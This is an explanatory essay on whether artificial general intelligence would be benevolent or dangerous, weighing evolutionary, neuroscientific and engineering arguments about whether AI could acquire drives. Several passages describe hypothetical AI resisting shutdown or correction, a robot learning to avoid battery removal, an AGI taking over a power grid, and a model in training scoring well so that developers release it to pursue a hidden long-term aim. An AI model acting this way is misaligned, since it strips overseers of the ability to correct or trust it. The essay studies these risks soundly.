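# Would artificial general intelligence be benevolent or dangerous? Evolution and the motives of AI

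## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. People who think such a system is possible disagree about how it would treat humans. Some expect it to be kind, or at least harmless. Others expect it to be dangerous, and some of them think it could end human control of the world or human life altogether. Much of the argument concerns evolution. Humans fear death, seek rank and fight over resources, and biologists trace these tendencies to natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common when they lead to more surviving copies of themselves. People don't yet agree on how closely making an AI resembles that process.

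In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, because AI never passed through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will act as natural selection on AI systems and favour selfish ones. Both sides accept that selection tends to produce drives for survival and dominance, but they disagree about whether AI is subject to it. A drive here is a standing disposition to seek or avoid something without being asked to. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich contrast the two claims in *The Selfish Machine*. They also note a worry that doesn't depend on evolution, which is that a capable machine might protect itself just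 to finish its work, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

### Four possible outcomes

There are at least four possibilities for how AGI might turn out, though writers on both sides often speak as if it must be either friendly or murderous. An argument against one possibility may not rule out the others. Suppose a government puts an AGI in charge of the dams on a large river and tells it to produce as much electricity as it can.

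A benevolent AGI aims at the good of people. It would leave enough water for the farms downstream even if nobody had mentioned farms, and it might refuse an order to cut off a rebellious province. An obedient AGI does what its operators tell it, so it would spare the farms or cut off the province if they asked. An indifferent AGI aims only to generate electricity. It would let the farms dry out if running the water through the turbines produced more power, though it would bear the farmers no ill will. A hostile AGI seeks to harm or subdue people, as the computers HAL and Skynet do in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

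The four differ in their aims, but aims alone do not determine results. A benevolent AGI with false beliefs about the river could cause a flood, while a hostile one without access to the dams could do little. The four are also hard to tell apart from outside, because they might all run the river the same way as long as the orders are decent and complete.

Zador and LeCun argue mainly against the idea that AI will be hostile. Their Scientific American article ends by saying that even in the worst case, a world war, robots would stay under human command and we "will have only ourselves to blame". Such obedience would not protect the people a commander ordered the robots to attack. Hendrycks worries instead about agents "indifferent to human flourishing", which he places at the bad end of the range of possible futures. The selfishness he has in mind requires no malice, so a reader could accept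 much of what Zador and LeCun write about killer robots and still share his worry.

### From Butler to friendly AI

The English novelist Samuel Butler raised the question four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he proposed that human beings were creating their own successors. He suggested that usefulness to man had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals and plants. The successors would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, mend them and build their young. He also saw that this reason might fail, since the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce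 by themselves. The letter, satirical in tone, then demands the immediate destruction of every machine.

The Turing Digital Archive's *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) is a lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing to the '51 Society in Manchester. Turing imagined machines that would never die and would sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers and concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", citing Butler's later novel *Erewhon* for the idea. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In a BBC talk of May 1951, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but remarked that people would still feel greatly humbled. In these passages he infers control directly from superior ability and gives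 the machines no motive for taking it.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

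Good later lost his optimism about the intelligence explosion, his longtime assistant told the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who recounts this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. A Roanoke College list of quotations from Barrat's book includes Good's amended opening, which replaces "survival" with "extinction", and his reason for the change, which was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

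Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked for more than the docility Good wanted, and gave the field the term "Friendly AI" for systems that make real plans in the world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He argued that every built-in human instinct evolved around a self, because selection worked mainly on individuals. A mind that nobody had built around a self would have no such centre, so if someone pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. In his account, a self-centred goal system is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away".

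Zador and LeCun relied on much the same premise eighteen years later. Yudkowsky did not find the premise reassuring. He thought the lack of selfishness made a friendly machine possible, but that its designers would still have to make it friendly.

### What natural selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich give in his versions of 1970 and 1985:

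1. Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
2. Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Fitness is the expected number of surviving copies or offspring that a variant leaves.
3. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

A small calculation shows the effect of these conditions. Suppose one member of a population in a hundred carries a variant that leaves 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by the ordinary type, and offspring are always the same type as their parent. The ratio of the variant to the ordinary type starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a tenth each generation. The variant is in the majority after 49 generations and makes up more than 99 per cent of the population after 100. The process stops if any one condition is removed. Without variation there are no types to select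 between, without a difference in fitness neither type gains on the other, and without heredity one generation's gains are not passed on to the next.

The list includes nothing about genes, bodies or even life. Lewontin's earlier version referred to observable bodily traits, but he dropped that reference in 1985. Hendrycks, who calls the third condition "retention", illustrates the point with web browsers. Early browsers differed, users spread some and abandoned others, and developers carried successful features into the next version. Eventually Microsoft built its Edge browser on the technology beneath Google's Chrome. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and a population can meet them strongly or barely. A herd of wild deer and a line of software products may both meet them but have little else in common.

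### Why a trait evolved and what the animal wants

Explaining why a trait spread is different from describing what goes on in the animal that has it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. According to Hendrycks, such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. The behaviour spread because the mother becomes ready to mate sooner, so the killer has more cubs of his own and passes the tendency to his sons. The lion himself acts on some more immediate desire. He knows nothing of genes and has no plan to maximise his descendants.

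The word "selfish" therefore has two senses in this debate. In biology, a trait is selfish if it increases the spread of its bearer's own information, often at others' expense, whereas in everyday use a person is selfish if he cares mainly about himself. A mother who starves so that her children can eat is unselfish in the everyday sense, but her devotion helps to spread her genes, and Hendrycks counts favouring one's relatives as selfish behaviour. He says explicitly that he is making no claim about conscious intent, and his examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker without a job. By this definition, much ordinary machinery is selfish. Showing that an AGI would scheme to stay switched on requires a further argument about what it would pursue and how.

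The gap also weakens the optimist's inference. Even if people fear death because of selection, it does not follow that only selection could make a system avoid being shut down. Wings evolved in birds, for example, but engineers also built them for aeroplanes.

### Two routes to altruism

Natural selection can produce altruism as well as aggression. Biologists call an act altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, and they have two standard explanations of how such behaviour can evolve.

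Kinship is the older of the two. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours a gene for helping when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by common descent. For full siblings *r* is one half. If a bird gives up one chick to help its sister raise three more, *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than the *c* of 1. The helping gene spreads because the sister's extra chicks carry, on average, more copies of it than the lost chick would have. For a first cousin *r* is only one eighth, so *rb* for the same help is 0.375 and the gene becomes rarer.

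The second route, reciprocity, needs no shared genes. Robert Trivers worked it out in 1971. In a simple model, two animals meet repeatedly, and at each meeting either can give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. After each meeting, the probability that they will meet again is *w*. If both help for as long as the other does, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. A cheat gains *b* once, and then its partner stops helping. An animal gains more by helping than by cheating if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to *wb* > *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the chance of another meeting must be above one third. In indirect reciprocity, a good reputation makes helping worthwhile, because third parties reward those they have seen helping.

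Neither route is likely to make an AGI and people altruistic toward each other. People and an AGI share no genes, and reciprocity lasts only while each side needs something from the other, which was the weak point in Butler's case for kindly machines. Boudry and Friederich report that Hendrycks expects both routes to fail once AI surpasses people in every kind of thinking. But both are ways altruism can arise without anyone choosing it. An AI's makers might try to make it altruistic on purpose, and how well they could do so depends on how they build it.

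### How present AI systems are made

Most of today's leading systems start as large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, and its developers first train it to predict text. The training program shows the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the network can continue almost any text, including arguments, computer code and stories about machines that resist being shut down. To turn this predictor into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and ask people to rate or compare its replies. A second model often learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the LLM to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely.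 This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it scores well. The same method works on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The score then depends on whether the model succeeds, whatever method it used. Finally, developers and customers run the model as an agent. Software lets it use tools, gives it the results and prompts it for the next step, in a loop that can run for hours with little supervision.

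Developers choose the text, the raters and the tasks, but the system's dispositions result from millions of small numerical corrections, and nobody writes them line by line. Zador and LeCun are right that no ancestor of an LLM had to escape a predator or win a mate. But LLMs learn from text written by people whose ancestors did, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Selection in Lewontin's sense may also occur among whole models, as companies keep the ones that perform and sell well, discard the rest, and build the next generation from those they kept.

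## Minds that evolved to run bodies

Whether a machine would want anything depends partly on why animals want things. Many neuroscientists hold that brains evolved to run bodies, and that hunger, fear and affection help them do so. People on both sides of the argument about AGI start from this account but disagree about what it implies for a machine without a body.

### Movement and upkeep

The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert argued in *The real reason for brains* (2011) that the brain evolved to control movement rather than to think or feel. He pointed out that, apart from sweating, an animal can affect the world only by contracting muscles, whether it is running, speaking or writing. Sight and memory therefore help an animal survive only if they change how it moves, now or later.

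The usual illustration is the sea squirt, described in a book excerpt on brain evolution in The Transmitter. Its tadpole-like larva swims with its tail, but the adult attaches itself to the sea floor and consumes its own brain. Wolpert tells this story, as Rodolfo Llinás did earlier in *I of the Vortex* (2001), which argues that only animals that move about need a brain, because they have to predict what they are moving into. The story is slightly oversimplified. The adult grows a new, simpler cluster of nerve cells that controls the muscles of its body wall, so even an animal that stays in one place has a body to regulate.

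Looking after a body means keeping its temperature, energy, salt and water within survivable limits, which physiologists call homeostasis. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer argued in 1988 that the brain does much of this by prediction, and coined the word "allostasis" for it. For example, the brain raises blood pressure as a person gets ready to stand, because waiting until the pressure dropped might be too late to prevent a faint. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett built on this idea in *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020). She compares the brain to an office that manages a budget of water, salt and glucose, and considers this its most important job.

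The neurologist Antonio Damasio treats feelings as the mental expression of how the body is doing. Thirst, for example, both registers a shortage of water and prompts the animal to drink. Part of his evidence comes from patients. One of them, whom he called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), still did well on intelligence tests after a brain tumour and surgery had damaged his frontal lobes. But Elliot felt little, and he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort his papers. The case suggests that people need feelings to choose well, but it concerns a brain that evolved to rely on them, and a machine built differently might not need them. Anil Seth, writing in Nautilus, goes beyond what Damasio's patients can show and argues that consciousness itself is rooted in the drive of living things to stay alive. He adds that he may be wrong, and that other theories allow for conscious computers.

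If brains evolved to run bodies, abstract reasoning is a late addition. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that evolution had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought this explained why computers could already play draughts as well as adults but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old. LLMs fit his observation, since they learned to reason from text without first learning to walk or find food. Engineers can evidently build much of abstract reasoning without the older abilities that came before it in evolution, but that alone doesn't settle whether any motives come with it.

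### How staying alive produces values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen sets out step by step how an organism comes to care about anything. He begins with autopoiesis, or self-production, the process by which a living thing constantly rebuilds its proteins, membranes and cells. Unlike a river, which does nothing to maintain itself when it dries up, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find a water hole.

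This rebuilding needs a steady supply of energy and materials, and a way to get rid of waste. If the rebuilding stops, the organism dies. Heylighen calls such an existence precarious and traces the distinction between good and bad to this precariousness. Food and shelter are good for the organism because they keep the rebuilding going, while poison and cold are bad because they threaten it.

Natural selection can enforce the distinction by killing, but an animal killed by a poisonous berry can't learn to avoid it. Animals that reject the berry in time are more likely to survive. The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism that stands in for natural selection by eliminating bad actions before they kill the animal. A bitter taste is one example, because it makes the animal spit out the berry.

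Evolution then added new selectors on top of the old ones. In Heylighen's account, the series starts with the cell membrane, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out. A bacterium that senses less food or more poison changes direction. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal with some imagination can foresee the pain and avoid the thorn. In people, the selectors also include curiosity, attachment and learned social norms.

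Selectors can misfire because they are proxies, so an animal may well eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous. An animal also has many selectors, and Heylighen denies that the brain adds them up into a single score. A hungry deer keeps grazing until a twig cracks, and then fear takes over. An animal guided in this way, like the lion that kills cubs, needs no desire to spread its genes.

### How a shortage becomes a motive

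Heylighen's argument is entirely verbal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide the mathematics for one part of it, the step from a bodily need to learned behaviour. Ordinary theories of reinforcement learning assume that an animal seeks reward but leave open where the reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the state of the body. In the simplest version, with one bodily variable,

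drive = distance between the set point and the current level

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose an animal's set point for energy is 100 and its current level is 60, so its drive is 40. A meal worth 30 brings the level to 90 and the drive down to 10, so the reward is 30. If the animal eats the same meal when its energy is already at 95, the level goes to 125 and the drive rises from 5 to 25, so the reward is minus 20.

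The simple version is flawed because it also values the meal at 30 for an animal at 40, whereas real animals value food more when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula corrects this by raising each deviation to a power *n*, adding the results for all the variables and taking the *m*th root, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deviation. The meal is then worth 1,500 to the animal at 60 and 2,700 to the one at 40. The formula also lowers the value of meeting one need when another is unmet. If the animal at 60 is also thirsty, with its water 50 below the set point, the same meal is worth only about 466.

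Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises reward in this sense also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, provided that it discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. For example, an animal at 60 could go straight to 100 and earn 40. It could also starve itself down to 10 and then recover to 100, losing 50 and then earning 90, for the same total of 40. Without discounting, the two options are equally good, even though the second could easily kill the animal. If each later step counts for nine tenths of the one before, the detour is worth only 31.

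The model also reproduces the kind of anticipation Sterling and Eyer had in mind. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) have since applied the model to the appetite for salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*.

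Researchers still don't know how well the formula describes real brains. For the argument about AI, it matters more that the formula doesn't require a biological body. It requires a quantity, a preferred level for that quantity, and a learner whose actions can change the quantity.

### Does a machine without a body lack drives?

Heylighen thinks that present AI systems, such as LLMs, have no wish to dominate people, because they produce things for others and don't produce or repair themselves. If the power supply to a data centre failed, the LLM running there would stop, and staff would restore the supply. The power supply plays no part in the model's decisions. In his terms, an LLM has "acquired preferences", which come from its training and its users, but no "inherent values".

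A 2016 post on the blog Defence-in-Depth starts from the same premise, that human motives begin in biology, and similarly concludes that an AGI whose reproduction didn't depend on its rank would have no reason to guard its prestige or favour its relatives. Unlike Heylighen, the post makes an exception for autonomy, because an AGI would have some function to perform and might need to preserve its autonomy to perform it.

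Heylighen's observation about the power supply is correct for a model that only answers questions, but his argument is weaker as a general claim that machines without a metabolism can't have goals. He describes a goal-directed system as one that acts to reach some state and counteracts whatever pushes it away. An autopilot does this when it brings an aircraft back on course after a gust of wind. Its goal came from its designers, but it would keep to its course against a passenger's wishes just as effectively as if the goal had evolved.

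Heylighen also describes reinforcement learning as a kind of vicarious selection that engineers borrowed from biology. If so, training can put selectors into a system that doesn't produce any of its own parts, and which selectors it puts there depends on what it rewards. He may be right that developers now reward usefulness and nothing much like hunger, but they could change that without giving the machine a metabolism.

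### The sociopath argument

Other writers find this lack of a body, or of the feelings that go with one, alarming. According to Futurism, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argued in a Wall Street Journal essay that chatbots without consciousness are bound to be dangerous sociopaths. He considers consciousness "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" for living together, and thinks that people without it "would necessarily be sociopaths". He proposes giving machines consciousness, so he evidently doesn't think it requires a living body. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that an AI can only simulate empathy, however skilfully, because it will never have the feelings that make empathy real and lasting.

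Crable compares AI to human sociopaths in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California. Sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain, but many learn to recognise it and respond suitably, which does little to stop them from doing harm. An AI that has learned to predict emotions and produce sympathetic replies may be in the same position. It may even be more dangerous, since a sociopath fears the consequences for himself, while an AI has no fear of pain or death to restrain it.

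The comparison has some force, but sociopaths cause harm because they want money, status or excitement and also lack the concern for others that would restrain them. A machine with no drives of its own would lack that concern, but it would also lack those ordinary motives for exploiting people. It would be more like the indifferent AGI that dries out the farms to make electricity than like a swindler. *The human biological advantage over AI* blurs this difference when it says that AI systems fake empathy in pursuit of "some selfish goal". That claim needs an explanation of where the selfish goal came from. The more careful Defence-in-Depth post doesn't expect a passionate machine with an agenda. It locates the danger in systems that carry out their tasks without understanding or empathy.

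Researchers have tested part of the argument in simulations. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) distinguished cognitive empathy (knowing what another feels) from affective empathy (being affected by it), and warned that machines with only cognitive empathy might behave like sociopaths. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built small simulated worlds in which they could switch each kind of empathy on and off.

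The simplest world copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. It has two agents, each with an energy level that is either high or low. At each step, a high level has a one in ten chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the Possessor, can reach the food. At each step it can eat or pass food to the Partner, which can only wait. The trial ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the fall in its own drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

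Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One had only its own energy to regulate, and it rarely passed any food. Another could also see the Partner's energy level, which made no useful difference. For a third version, they added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

This Possessor couldn't see the Partner's state, but it learned to pass food often, apparently as a precaution, and both agents stayed well for long periods. The fourth version, which had the combined drive and could also see the Partner's level, learned to pass food when the Partner was low.

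The pattern held in two larger worlds where agents had to fetch and carry food. In one, Yoshida and Man made the Possessor infer the Partner's state from an outward expression, which it learned to read by studying how its own expressions varied with its energy. Pairs in which the Possessor could read the Partner's state but lacked the combined drive lasted about 350 steps. Pairs with only the combined drive lasted about 2,150 steps, and pairs with both lasted longest, at about 2,800.

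The result supports Christov-Moore and colleagues' warning, because information about need produced no help without a motive to use it. It gives less support to the idea that empathy requires a body. These agents were tiny neural networks, and their energy was a number in a program. They helped because the experimenters had included the Partner's need in the drive. A weight of minus 0.5 would have rewarded the Possessor for letting the Partner go hungry. The method for reading expressions also works only because both agents produce them in the same way, which people and an AI wouldn't.

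Restraint might also come from sources other than empathy, including rules and the habits an LLM picks up from human writing. But Crable reports that Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who prompts chatbots to take on personalities, finds it easy to make them act like psychopaths or narcissists, while asking for extreme kindness only makes them neutral. The article gives no figures, and how a chatbot plays a part on request may be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

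### Building machines with something to lose

Damasio's answer to the sociopath problem is to give machines a stake in their own survival. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They want an intelligent machine to have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation, and to regulate its internal state as an organism does. They propose building it with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, some of them able to sense damage. They suggest that such a machine could have something equivalent to feelings and would cope better with changing surroundings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their complaint that today's robots "are not designed to represent the internal state of their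 operations" in a way they could experience. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must also plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", and Yoshida and Man's combined drive is a very simple version of that.

Heylighen argues that a battery could not replace a soft body, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity, whereas an organism is sensitive throughout to small changes in its condition. He is discussing feeling, and he may be right about that, although there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine. His argument is much less convincing when applied to drives.

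A phone has a battery but no drive to charge it, because the phone doesn't learn from the battery's level. Suppose a household robot learns by Keramati and Gutkin's rule, with a set point of 100 and a charge of 60. Thirty units of charge would give it a reward of 30, just as the meal did for the animal. It would learn to do whatever gets it to a socket, which might include unplugging a lamp, and it might learn to keep away from anyone who tends to remove its battery. Similarly, an AI agent that lost reward whenever its remaining processor time fell below some level would learn to save processor time or obtain more. Neither the robot nor the agent would have to feel anything. A supply becomes the object of a drive through its connection to the reward, and that connection can exist in software alone.

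*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to make such a stand-in more like a body. A simulated agent's eyesight could get worse as its energy ran down, its limbs could wear out, and computation could use energy and produce heat. An agent that neglected itself would then become less able to recover. Some failures would be permanent, whereas in ordinary training the program resets the world and the agent starts again.

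They expect agents under these conditions to become caring as well as careful. An agent that wants to survive for a long time should keep its options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it benefits from keeping useful partners in good condition. They suggest that the agent may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. It should also avoid drastic actions that it can't undo.

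Yoshida and Man's results only partly support this hope. In the largest of their worlds, either agent could have an accident and then need its partner to feed it, so even a selfish agent had some reason to keep the other alive. Agents that regulated only their own energy still didn't learn to help. A defender of the theory could reply that these agents gave too little weight to future rewards. Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99 per step made a reward 100 steps away worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a given agent had only about a 5 per cent chance of an accident within those 100 steps. Agents that gave the future more weight might have done better, but their help would then depend on needing the partner, as kindness did for Butler's machines. The expected caution has a similar limit. An AGI in charge of the dams could keep its own options open by taking over the rest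 of the power grid, which would remove many of everyone else's options.

Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that a machine with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They offer no experiment on either point, and vulnerable people usually resist being killed. If Man and Damasio are right that a will to survive would make machines work better in unpredictable places, companies will have a commercial reason to build it in, even if it makes the machines less willing to be shut down.

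## The case that AGI would have no drives of its own

Many scientists see no reason why a machine should have a will to survive if nobody builds one into it. They think people expect an AGI to be ambitious because the most intelligent creatures they know are other people, whose intelligence comes with ambition. The argument is older than LLMs, and several writers restated it in 2025 and 2026 with current systems in mind.

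### Intelligence without ambition

*Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2015 complaint that AI horror stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In these stories, the robot that overthrows its makers behaves like a male primate who wants the top rank. Pinker thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Female psychology evolved too, so a machine needn't resemble that either, but Pinker only had to show that the male kind isn't inevitable.

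Pinker gave his reasoning in more detail four years later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People both reason well and want to defeat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both traits. He attributes the wish to dominate to one circuit in the brain of one primate species, and says no law forces intelligent systems to become megalomaniacs.

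In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun make the same point with horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to dominate. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in close, cooperative groups with no clear ranking, while males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and males sometimes fight over females, but the females don't seek dominance. The two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain why the males fight more, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

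The elephants are good evidence that a clever animal can lack a desire for rank, but not that it can lack a desire to survive, because female elephants avoid danger just as males do. An animal with no interest in rank can also still harm others, as when a peaceful herd destroys a farmer's crop in a night because it is hungry.

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist who founded the research company Numenta, finds a similar division in the human brain. As Kirkus Reviews summarises the book, all animals have an older, deeper brain that controls survival and reproduction, but only mammals have a neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and thought. The neocortex lets people devote their lives to mathematics or music "in defiance of the old brain's genetic urging" to fight rivals and pursue sexual partners. Hawkins compares the neocortex's model of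 the world to a map. A general can use a map to plan an attack, and a merchant can use the same map to plan a trading journey, but nothing in the map favours either use. By this analogy, a machine that copied only the neocortex would have a model of the world but no goals of its own.

Many neuroscientists reject this picture of a new brain on top of an old one, and Lisa Feldman Barrett argues against it in the first of her *Seven and a Half Lessons*. Hawkins's argument about machines may not depend on it, though, because engineers could separate knowledge from motives in a machine even if evolution never did so in the brain.

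### Goals supplied from outside

More recent versions of the argument start from how people build and use AI. Heylighen calls AI systems "allotelic", from the Greek words for "other" and "goal", because their goals come from someone else. An LLM only works out steps towards whatever a user has asked for, whereas a person can decide what is worth doing. People also keep the systems they find useful, so he expects AI to be submissive and to flatter its users rather than compete with them.

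Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that much of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every context and belong to a self that wants to go on existing, while a program has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan's prediction that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

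Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth knows nothing about the deceptive markings on its wings, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. Once a company has released an LLM, fooling a user has no effect on the model's future copies. He therefore thinks LLMs only appear to deceive, although he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough.

His contrast between the two kinds of goal is too sharp. Evolved drives also depend on context, as Heylighen's example of the grazing deer shows, and a goal can be broad and lasting without having evolved. If a company told an AI system to keep the business profitable for the next twenty years, the goal would come from outside the system, but it would be neither narrow nor short-term.

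The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether AGI would be a single entity that could have drives. He made the argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), an essay he revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. An animal has to stay alive continuously to pass on its genes, whereas developers can stop, copy and restart a program whenever they like. Training also doesn't score a model on whether it continues to exist. Many AI products already combine dozens of models, which software starts for one job and shuts down afterwards. Drexler also mentions systems that pool what many running copies have learned, so that knowledge accumulates even though no individual copy lasts.

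He proposes to organise powerful AI the way large institutions organise difficult work, with separate stages for planning, choosing, carrying out and checking. For the dams, some models could draft schedules for releasing water and others could predict how each would affect the farms. Officials would choose a schedule, and separate programs would open the gates within fixed limits and report the results. Every part could be extremely intelligent without having any drive to keep itself running.

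Short-lived parts can still serve a long-lived aim. A company can pursue the same market for decades while its staff come and go, because new employees learn the aim from its plans and records. A series of models could likewise pick up an aim from a shared memory or task list.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ in detail, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does not by itself include a drive to survive, gain power or dominate.
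2. Humans and other animals have such drives because of natural selection.
3. Nothing except natural selection gives a system such drives, unless someone deliberately builds them in.
4. An AGI will come from design and training, not from natural selection.
5. Therefore an AGI will have no such drives unless someone deliberately builds them in.

Few people dispute that intelligence can exist without ambition. Many people who fear AGI also rely on a similar idea, the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

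The conclusion depends on the claim that natural selection is the only source of these drives apart from deliberate design. Without that claim, the argument shows only that an AGI needn't have them, not that it won't.

Pinker's own theory of purpose makes the claim hard to defend. He explains purpose as control that reduces the difference between the current state and a goal state, and he stresses that machines can have it as well as animals. He can still say that evolution gave humans their particular taste for dominance, but he can't rule out that some other process could give a machine a goal that leads it to resist people.

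Drexler allows that a survival drive could have other sources. A system could come to preserve itself through reinforcement learning, through imitation of the people in its training text, or because its designers gave it a lasting goal. A company using AI to maximise profit could produce similar behaviour. Drexler claims only that survival drives don't arise by default from current methods, and that developers can detect and correct these more accidental tendencies more easily than they could an inborn drive. His position is more defensible than Boudry's or Kaplan's, but it relies on developers to detect and correct these tendencies.

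Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how training could favour an unwanted aim. Suppose a model in training aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the distant future. It will have more influence over paperclips if its developers release it, so it has a reason to score well, and training then strengthens whatever made it score well. A model that aimed only to do its tasks might score just as well. The example shows how a long-term aim could persist through training once it had appeared, but not how likely it is to appear.

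Drexler thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect dangerous drives. As he describes the dispute, they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would become a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some safe design exists. That would be fair if the only question were whether a safe AGI is possible. But people also want to know whether the AGIs that companies and governments build will be safe. One dangerous system might be enough to cause a disaster, and the existence of a safe design doesn't stop developers from choosing a different one.

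### Whether planning needs a motive

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in *Book review*, agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex is a general learning system but objects that such a system can't plan without some motivating signal. A model of the world can predict what will follow from an action, but planning also requires a way to decide which actions are worth considering and which outcomes are better. Suppose researchers ask a machine version of the neocortex for a malaria vaccine. The machine has to choose what to read, which molecules to examine and when to give up on an idea, and each choice requires something that ranks the options. Without any such signal, the machine would never produce a vaccine, however much it knew.

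Byrnes also asks how the two parts of the brain work together. In Hawkins's account, the neocortex can tell whether a person is popular, but caring about it comes from the old brain, which understands too little to tell. Byrnes has found no explanation of how the two connect, in Hawkins's book or anywhere else. Engineers who wanted a machine to care about human welfare might face the same difficulty, because a simple reward signal can't recognise welfare and a learned model could recognise it without caring about it.

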